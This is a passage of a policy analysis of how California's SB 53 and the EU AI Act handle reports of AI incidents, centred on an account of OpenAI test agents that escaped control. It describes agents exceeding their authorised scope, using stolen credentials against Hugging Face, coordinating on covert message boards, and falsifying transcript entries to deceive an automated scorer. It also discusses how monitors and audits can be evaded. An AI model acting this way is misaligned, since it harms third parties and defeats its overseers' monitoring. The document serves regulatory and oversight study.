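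The software's assessments were also sometimes too lenient. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change at Hugging Face and gave it a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

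One problem with using GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst was that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR found no example of the model deliberately misleading the investigators, but could not rule it out. Future auditors could reduce this risk by having models from several companies examine the same records. They could also plant known violations among the transcripts to measure how many the models find. METR's search for falsified entries missed some by the agent that had founded the main message board.

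Even so, an audit of this kind is much better than none. The investigators traced individual messages to the agents that wrote them, tested whether their records were complete, and corrected OpenAI's first account of the motive. For an ordinary product, an auditor could start with a smaller question, such as whether any agent used a credential that nobody had issued to it. The auditor can answer that by searching access logs, without interpreting millions of words of reasoning.

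### Agents that behave differently under test

The July records came from a test in which OpenAI had removed several safeguards, so they are poor evidence of how often GPT-5.6 Sol exceeds its authorised scope when working for customers. An auditor would need customers' logs to measure that. Those logs raise privacy problems, and the developer may not hold them.

Agents may also adapt to what they expect to be checked. In July they expected the scorer to read their actions, so they worked on falsifying the record of them. They made little effort to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to look at it. The undisguised reasoning made the investigation much easier, but auditors cannot count on having it in future, since models penalised for such reasoning may learn to hide it.

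In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

Auditors will therefore need more evidence from sources that agents cannot alter, such as network records and logs kept by the services the agents contact. METR already used Hugging Face's timeline for some technical details of the intrusion. Such logs can establish that an agent copied a database even if its transcript is false. They show much less about why the agent did so, which a developer needs to know to correct the training.

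### Yearly audits and investigations after incidents

An annual audit would also have been unlikely to catch the July agents in time. About two months passed between the first note on OpenAI's package service and the end of the attack on Hugging Face, so an audit on a random date would have had roughly a one-in-six chance of falling within that period. Even then, the auditor would have had to look at the right system. Annual audits are better suited to problems that persist, such as staff who lack the authority to stop a test or a monitoring programme that leaves out research systems.

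An investigation after an incident can concentrate on one set of events while the records still exist. METR began work nine days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and by then OpenAI had erased the earlier message board. Illinois's audit section does not require an investigation after an incident, although an auditor could examine the company's response in the next annual audit. A law requiring such an investigation would have to say which incidents were serious enough, and legislators have struggled with that question even for the simpler duty to report incidents.

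## California's SB 53 and the incident it did not cover

When the agents attacked Hugging Face in July, California already had a law requiring some AI incidents to be reported, but its definition of a reportable incident did not cover the attack. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first law of its kind in the US. According to the officials who run its reporting scheme, OpenAI did not have to report the attack to them.

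### Who must report, and how quickly

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, applies the reporting duty to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. A company that only deploys agents built on someone else's model has no duty to report.

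Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

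The developer must report such an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short statement describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law doesn't require logs, prompts or a root cause. A developer that learns more afterwards may amend its report but does not have to.

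If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But this shorter deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and most of the definitions of that term require harm to have happened. If an agent escaped from a test and took over a hospital's ventilators but had not yet hurt a patient, SB 53 would require a warning only if the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes, even though a warning would be most useful at that point.

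The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not mention sharing them with victims of an incident or other companies at risk. From 2027, the Office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals. On Cal OES's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the Office also invites members of the public to submit incidents, although officials need not review those.

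A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. SB 53 sets no penalty for a smaller frontier developer that ignores the same duty.

Large developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. This requirement comes closest to fitting the July incident, when OpenAI was running an unreleased model in its own research. But the summaries cover risks a company has assessed, which may not include things that have gone wrong. They are also confidential, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned the message boards.

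### The definitions applied to July

The definition about weights is the easiest to rule out. Even if the agents that attacked OpenAI's research systems in July reached a model's weights, there is no sign that this hurt anyone.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as Illinois does, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The agents' conduct fits the definition, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the law lists as routes to catastrophe. But the known damage is too small, since it consists mainly of copied data, exposed credentials and repair costs. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. A lawyer might argue that a catastrophic risk can materialise in a smaller harm, since the law defines it as a risk and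 not as an outcome, but it is hard to say that a risk of more than 50 deaths has materialised if nobody has died.

SB 53 does not define loss of control. On any ordinary meaning OpenAI lost control of its agents, but again nobody was injured.

The injury requirement would exclude many of the cases that have come to light since. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups filed against five AI companies, lists several. Agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, entered an Australian government health database, sent a false report to Philadelphia's police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. All four incidents would worry a government, but none appears to have caused a death, an injury or a billion dollars of damage.

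The remaining definition, deception, is the only one that does not require harm. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's exception is narrower than that. It applies only to the deception definition, and only when an evaluation is "designed to elicit this behavior", where the behavior is deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well agents could exploit weaknesses in chosen pieces of software.

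OpenAI could reply that a hacking test without safeguards is meant to get agents to bypass security controls. A court might accept that, but the agents were supposed to defeat the controls in the exercise, not those on OpenAI's own network. The exception would not cover the first message board, because agents started it in May during training runs.

It is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI. The false entries METR found in their transcripts were only small trials, but they are clearly a deceptive technique. However, METR thinks the agents meant to fool the automated scorer, and SB 53 does not settle whether a scorer is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring".

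The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not explain how to measure the increase. Hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on another company for days before OpenAI noticed, which is good evidence that a much worse attack is possible. But under the law, the manner of the deception must demonstrate the risk, and a few test entries in a transcript are much weaker evidence than the attack itself. On balance, the Office's conclusion that the incident was not reportable seems right, though the deception definition makes the question closer than the injury requirement suggests. The Office had reached this conclusion by 10 August, 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports.

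A duty to report would probably not have changed much in July. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, so a report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. If the reporting period had started on 27 June, when responders saw agents using the package service as a message board, the deadline would have been 12 July, the day after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers. The state would then have received a short statement about a message board, but SB 53 would have given it no power to stop the tests.

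### How the threshold became so high

The gap resulted from deliberate changes to the bill. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written shortly before the bill passed, lists the changes that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". They also dropped the independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and replaced public disclosure of internal-use assessments with the confidential summaries. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed it.

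The part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers keeps a slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident, which also covers a theft of model weights that only damages property. This affects which employees the law protects but does not change what a company must report.

### The August hearing

On 10 August, the Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A spokesperson for the Office later told Mission Local, which published the article, that the law was never meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents to the state.

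The Office has a point, because AI companies lose laptops and fall for fraudulent emails like any other business, and an office that received all those reports might miss the important ones. But in July OpenAI's own models carried out the attack. A rule could separate incidents in which a model exceeds its authorised scope from those in which an AI company is the victim of an ordinary crime.

The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, defends the law's limited reach in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. It favours disclosure and incident reporting over rigid technical requirements because they allow rules to respond to "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". This is a reasonable argument against strict rules made in advance, but a weaker one against a broader reporting duty, since agents have now demonstrated the risk and regulators need reports to learn about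 further examples.

State Sen. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the incident because it had several triggers. This is plausible, since the final version of SB 1047 would have made developers report, within 72 hours, incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including through a model acting on its own or a critical failure of controls. Neither trigger required an injury. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack raised the risk of critical harm, and a report after the event would not have protected Hugging Face. The bill's other duties, such as audits and the ability to shut a model down, may support Wiener's argument better, because they might have exposed OpenAI's weaknesses earlier.

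Governor Newsom's office answered such criticism by pointing out that he had signed SB 53, which a spokesperson said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The definition of a critical safety incident is not part of that review, so the legislature would have to take up the July gap on its own initiative.

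### Doubts about compliance

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the thresholds for an incident report when SB 53 passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Confidentiality makes her doubt hard to resolve. If the Office receives no reports, there may have been no qualifying incidents, or developers may not have reported them.

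ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted this difficulty, arguing that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and so leaves the state dependent on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

The public parts of the law are easier to check, and they have already led to one dispute. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. In May OpenAI published one, promising to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times by publishing no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

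OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, that policy has no assessment for loss of control. The published documents are missing tiers, which is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI did not do what its new framework described, though a court would have to decide whether this broke the law. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

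*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a critical first step but concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

### OpenAI's request to extend the law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, becoming the first major AI company to do so. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company had opposed SB 1047 and had supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. Eighteen days before OpenAI's request, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of hacks by agents.

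Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger security throughout development to stop models from circumventing a company's internal controls.

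SB 53's reporting duty already covers unreleased models, since it applies to any frontier model and the report must mention internal use. The duty to monitor would be the main change, because the 15-day reporting period starts only when a developer discovers an incident. OpenAI's monitoring of recorded reasoning did not cover the July evaluations.

The proposed definition would also cover more incidents because it does not require an injury. It clearly covers the attack on Hugging Face, and it covers the intrusion in which Anthropic's Opus 4.7 reached a company's database. It probably does not cover the changes to the German wiki, because anyone can edit it. It also does not cover the attack on OpenAI's own research systems, which had no outside victim, although the request for stronger internal security addresses that problem.

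However, OpenAI's request concerns monitoring. If the legislature adopted only that wording, a developer would have to watch for an attack like the one in July but would not have to report it to the state. A useful amendment would also need to change the definition of a critical safety incident so that it covers such attacks.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode found OpenAI's professed support for SB 53 "a little funny" given its earlier conduct, but he welcomed the specific request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers.

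Others suspect that OpenAI would benefit from the rules. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a maker of AI control systems, said new monitoring duties would make younger developers pay for staff, technology and review committees. He argued that this would slow them down and create a "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI has reported that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In 2025 it used much the same argument as Kimura against state rules, telling Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot".

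Kimura also accepts that the safeguards may be necessary, and sees no contradiction in a rule that both protects the public and helps OpenAI. The existing thresholds partly address the objection. If a modern chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million chip-hours, which at $3 an hour costs more than $80 million. Few early-stage companies spend that much, and those that build on other developers' models would not be frontier developers. Legislators could also limit the monitoring duty to large frontier developers, though a smaller company's agents could then do the same damage without being monitored. The objection would be stronger if California later lowered the thresholds.

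OpenAI has already paid for much of this monitoring, so a law would impose similar costs on its rivals. This gives the company a commercial reason to ask for one, but a common rule also makes sense because without it, a developer that spends money and time on containment can lose ground to a competitor that doesn't.

OpenAI made its request only days before California's legislative session ended on 31 August, and there is no sign that legislators amended SB 53 before then. The new legislature first meets on 7 December.

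### The Attorney General's case

Attorney General Rob Bonta has meanwhile pursued OpenAI under older laws. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry complied with California law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

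On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. Unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with the rights of the community. Neither law requires 50 deaths or an injury, so Bonta can bring a case over an incident that OpenAI had no duty to report.

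Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while it knowingly ran dangerous ones without adequate safeguards. The complaint states that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

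These are allegations, and one fits poorly with OpenAI's technical report. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In the technical report, an alert on OpenAI's own network came first. In both accounts, OpenAI found out days late.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The state wants money and a court order to stop the risky activities. The California Department of Justice argues in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

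The case may take years, and a court may decide that a nuisance law written long before AI is poorly suited to software tests. But the case could force OpenAI to hand over records of the 80 or more incidents, which would give the state far more information than the short statement SB 53 requires.

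## The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents

OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack to California, but it did notify the European Union. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. This duty covers some incidents in which nobody is injured, so its threshold is in some ways lower than California's. But lawyers disagree about whether it covers models that a company uses only internally, such as the one that carried out most of the July attack.

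### What Article 55 requires

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Article 55 applies only to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies that build on a model. A bank that only deploys an agent built on such a model has no duty under this article.

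Article 55(1)(c), which Mishcon de Reya quotes, requires these providers to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Because the duty also covers tracking and documenting, a provider that kept no usable records could break the law even if it promptly reported what it knew.

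The Act requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. A provider probably complies if it takes two days to confirm that its model was involved, and probably does not if it waits two months for a complete root cause analysis. Most real cases will fall between the two.

Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI system, or an incident involving one, that directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

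Unlike SB 53, the definition has no billion-dollar minimum for property damage, and a breach of people's rights can qualify even if nobody is hurt. But DLA Piper points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. For example, it is unclear whether €200,000 of repair costs counts as serious harm to property. The requirement that a disruption be "irreversible" also excludes many incidents. If an agent took over a hospital's ventilators and staff regained control within an hour, before any patient suffered, the disruption would be serious but perhaps not irreversible.

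The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers these terms, but it is written for providers of high-risk AI systems, who report under Article 73 rather than Article 55. Model providers can use its reasoning, but it does not determine when Article 55 requires them to report.

### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts prepared the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, and its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines for the duty to report "without undue delay". The Code is voluntary, and providers may show compliance by other means, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). A company that doesn't sign must still report serious incidents, but isn't bound by these deadlines.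 OpenAI signed in 2025.

Under Commitment 9 of the Code, the time allowed for the initial report depends on what the model's involvement led to:

| Result | Initial report due within | Listed in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days | No |
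| Death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

The deadline for reporting a death is longer than the deadline for reporting a hacked server, probably because authorities can still limit an attack that is spreading, and a death may take longer to connect with a model.

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, not when the incident happens. A suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm is enough. The Code allows later reports in exceptional circumstances.

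The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The Code's glossary gives that definition priority over any competing interpretation, so a provider could argue that it must report a breach only if the breach also caused one of the listed harms. On this reading, the five-day deadline would still shorten the time for reporting a breach that seriously damaged property from 15 days to five. On a wider reading, signatories have promised to report every serious breach, whether or not it caused a listed harm. This reading draws support from the Code's request that signatories interpret their commitments in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

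### What the reports must contain

The initial report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It must also state what the provider has done and what the provider recommends the authorities do. The provider must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. SB 53 requires only a short statement, with no follow-up.

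An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The provider therefore has some control over when the 60 days begin. A company still building new safeguards can reasonably call an incident unresolved for months, although it must keep sending updates in the meantime.

Under the Code, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This statement is meant to reassure companies whose lawyers would otherwise advise them not to report doubtful cases. The Commission repeated the assurance when it published a reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* dates the template to 4 November 2025. The assurance probably helps, but it doesn't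 stop a court or regulator from using the facts in a report against the company.

The Code also says that providers must keep records before anything goes wrong because the information is often scattered and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident. This happened at OpenAI in July, when staff rebuilt the package service and wiped the agents' first message board. Signatories must keep the documentation they gather for at least five years.

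### Near misses and monitoring

The Act does not mention near misses. The Code gives providers several duties related to near misses, but does not require them to report one when it happens.

A provider must take near misses into account when it identifies a model's risks. If near misses suggest that those risks are unacceptable, the provider must reassess its safety framework. If they materially undermine its stated reasons for considering the model safe enough, it must also update the model's report and get the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. A serious incident report can also include data on near misses, if the provider finds a pattern connected to the incident. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss only after the provider has revised a long report or after a serious incident has occurred.

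On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's responders found that agents were using the package service to get further into the research network. No outsider had yet suffered serious harm, as far as anyone knows, so this was arguably a near miss. If the Code applied to those agents, OpenAI would have had good reason to reassess its framework. But the Code requires only that a provider update the model's report within a "reasonable amount of time", so OpenAI could have complied without telling the AI Office before 11 July, when agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

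The Code does more to make companies look for incidents. Providers must monitor their models after release. Samwald and colleagues list possible methods, including bug bounties, privacy-preserving logs, checks of hidden chains of thought, and searches of software repositories and public forums for patterns of use. To find serious incidents, providers must consider these methods and review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and other companies how to report problems to them. Some independent evaluators must get free access to the providers' most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and to any available chains of thought.

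These duties partly solve the problem that a company can avoid reporting incidents by never looking for them. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, observes that monitoring public forums could have found the agents on the German wiki. Outside researchers discovered them in roughly that way. But the listed methods are examples, and a provider may choose others. Monitoring after release also begins, by definition, when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to sell the research model behind most of the July attack.

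### The Hugging Face report

OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office as well as to the public, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes.

The attack fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which must be reported within five days. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, so an initial report was due by 25 July. If OpenAI submitted that report on the last day and the incident remained unresolved, an update was due by 22 August, four days before the company published its technical report.

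Even a five-day deadline would have come too late to warn Hugging Face, which had already detected the intrusion itself. The follow-up reports are probably more useful in a case like this, because in them OpenAI must explain to a regulator what the agents did, which inputs led to it and which safeguards failed. In METR's investigation, by contrast, OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine and publish.

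It is less certain that the attack met the Act's own definition. Nobody died, and no critical infrastructure is known to have suffered irreversible disruption. Someone could argue that the cost of repairing Hugging Face's systems was serious harm to property. Agents also copied rows from private datasets into public repositories. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so if those rows contained Europeans' personal data, the attack may have led to an infringement of rules that protect that right.

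*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The reporting duty is therefore a weak basis for early warning, since it could miss an attack similar to one it covers.

### Conflicting accounts of the German wiki

It is unclear whether OpenAI filed a formal report about DseWiki, the German programmers' site where its agents made more than 15,000 edits. Hennis, who writes for a training company, reported on 8 September that the Commission had confirmed on 7 September that it had received a serious incident report from OpenAI. According to Hennis, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission was examining the report, but did not say when it had arrived or which article OpenAI had filed it under.

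Ten days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Both accounts seem to be based on the same Commission warning that incident reporting is "not just a tick-box". Euractiv's version is probably more reliable, because its reporter asked the Commission directly which incidents OpenAI had reported, but the two accounts still contradict each other.

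Hennis makes a good case that OpenAI may not have been legally required to report the incident. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account points to an infringement of fundamental rights. Filling a largely dormant wiki with messages falls well short of serious harm to property. The Code's class of cybersecurity breaches does not obviously apply either, because anyone could edit the site. The agents shared ideas for attacking it, but planning an attack is at most a near miss.

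If OpenAI filed a report, it chose to report a case it could have argued was below the threshold. Hennis thinks the Code's assurance about wrongdoing made this easier, and that a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad after OpenAI had publicly promised to disclose more. If OpenAI did not file, it may have read the definition as Hennis does. The public would then have learned of the edits only because outsiders looked for them.

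According to Hennis, Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything publicly. That timing would matter if a report was due, because the Code's longest deadline is 15 days from the date a provider learns of its model's involvement.

### No formal report on RubyGems

In September, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had submitted no formal incident report about the flood of packages on RubyGems in May, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Researchers had published their evidence against OpenAI's agents a week earlier, on 11 September.

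OpenAI calls the agents' tasks harmless and says it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. That reply may not be enough under the Code, because a reasonable suspicion that the model caused a serious breach is enough to start the five-day period. The period ended on 16 September if OpenAI first had such a suspicion because of the researchers' account, or earlier if it had already found the activity in its logs.

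OpenAI could still argue that the breach was not serious, because RubyGems stopped the attack within about a day and nobody has shown that agents obtained working credentials. But the attack hit a registry that programmers worldwide rely on, and some of the code tried to steal API keys. The attack seems closer to a reportable cyberattack than the wiki does, though the Act's definition would again require one of the listed harms.

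Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty fairly narrowly, since it reported the Hugging Face incident, apparently its most serious, but not the others. Three cases are limited evidence, but they fit that explanation. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of misbehaving models and announced an internal framework to speed up its reporting.

### Models that never leave the company

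Lawyers also disagree about whether the duty covers a model that a company never puts on the market. The argument that it does not starts from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* finds the same exclusion in Article 2(8), which sets the scope of the whole Act.

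Zhang Ying's legal commentary on unreleased models, *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (Huxiu, 2026), adds that a provider is a company that places a model on the market, and that placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. These definitions suggest that a company has no Article 55 duties for an unreleased model, because it is not yet that model's provider. Zhang regards this as a structural flaw in a law that legislators wrote for finished models, and thinks lawmakers may eventually create a category of "quasi-provider" for companies still training or testing a model.

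*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the same problem for models that escape during testing. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the lawyers quoted in that article argue that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach.

Several texts support a wider reading of the duty. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to deal with systemic risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. *Recital 115*, reproduced on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, explains that the duty applies if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Samwald and colleagues extend incident reporting to "the entire model lifecycle", including development before release.

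These passages are helpful but not decisive. Recitals explain an EU law and cannot override its articles, and the Code cannot extend the Act. A supporter of the narrow reading could also argue that "development" means further work on a model the company already sells, or work on a model that later reaches the market.

Recital 97 of the Act may give the wider reading better support. It exempts a company's own model used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A research model that helps train a commercial one might fail the first condition, and a model whose agents copy strangers' personal data might fail the second, even if the company meant to keep the model in the laboratory. Andrš (2026) similarly concludes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, another Lawfare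 article, that the Act may cover models a company never releases.

Part of the dispute doesn't apply to the Hugging Face attack, because one of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards for the test, but under the Code, a version with few or no safeguards still counts as a version of the same model. Only about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model's link to the attack is weak, but the duty to report also covers indirect causes.

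If the same test had used only the research model, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument that it did not have to report the incident, even though Hugging Face would have suffered much the same damage. Anthropic's third intrusion is closer to this situation, because an internal research model broke into another company's application.

The narrow reading follows the wording of the definitions more closely, but the wider one fits the law's purpose better. An exemption for research is easy to justify while the work stays in the laboratory, but much harder once an experiment has entered another company's servers. No court has yet had to choose between the two readings, and an amendment stating that the exemption ends when a model affects outside systems would settle the question sooner than waiting for a ruling.

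### The AI Office's questions

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has since been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum penalty for a missing report is $1 million.

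Within weeks, the AI Office used its power to demand information. On 29 August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the office had sent formal requests to developers of the most advanced models, Huxiu reports. More than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission has not published the full list.

Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the requests covered three topics, which she described in a speech in Dublin five days later as security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. This suggests that the Commission wants to examine internal testing, whatever lawyers conclude about the research exemption.

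OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the Hugging Face attack and the intrusions at three other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises Euronews' report that the AI Office judged those documents insufficient before sending its requests. A formal request has more force because a company can no longer choose which facts to include, and the Act allows fines for incomplete or misleading answers.

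In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it wants to know how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also wants information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The question about the number of incidents suggests that the reporting duty may not be working as intended. If it were, the AI Office would already know of every serious incident, though perhaps not of the lesser ones. California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI withheld similar information from his office. The AI Office may have more success in obtaining it if it can establish that the Act covers the tests.

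### Calls for full enforcement

In an open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act and the Code. The signatories want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market.

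The letter also argues that the strictest duties depend too heavily on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The RubyGems case supports this argument, because the AI Office learned of that incident without a formal report from OpenAI, after outside researchers had investigated it.

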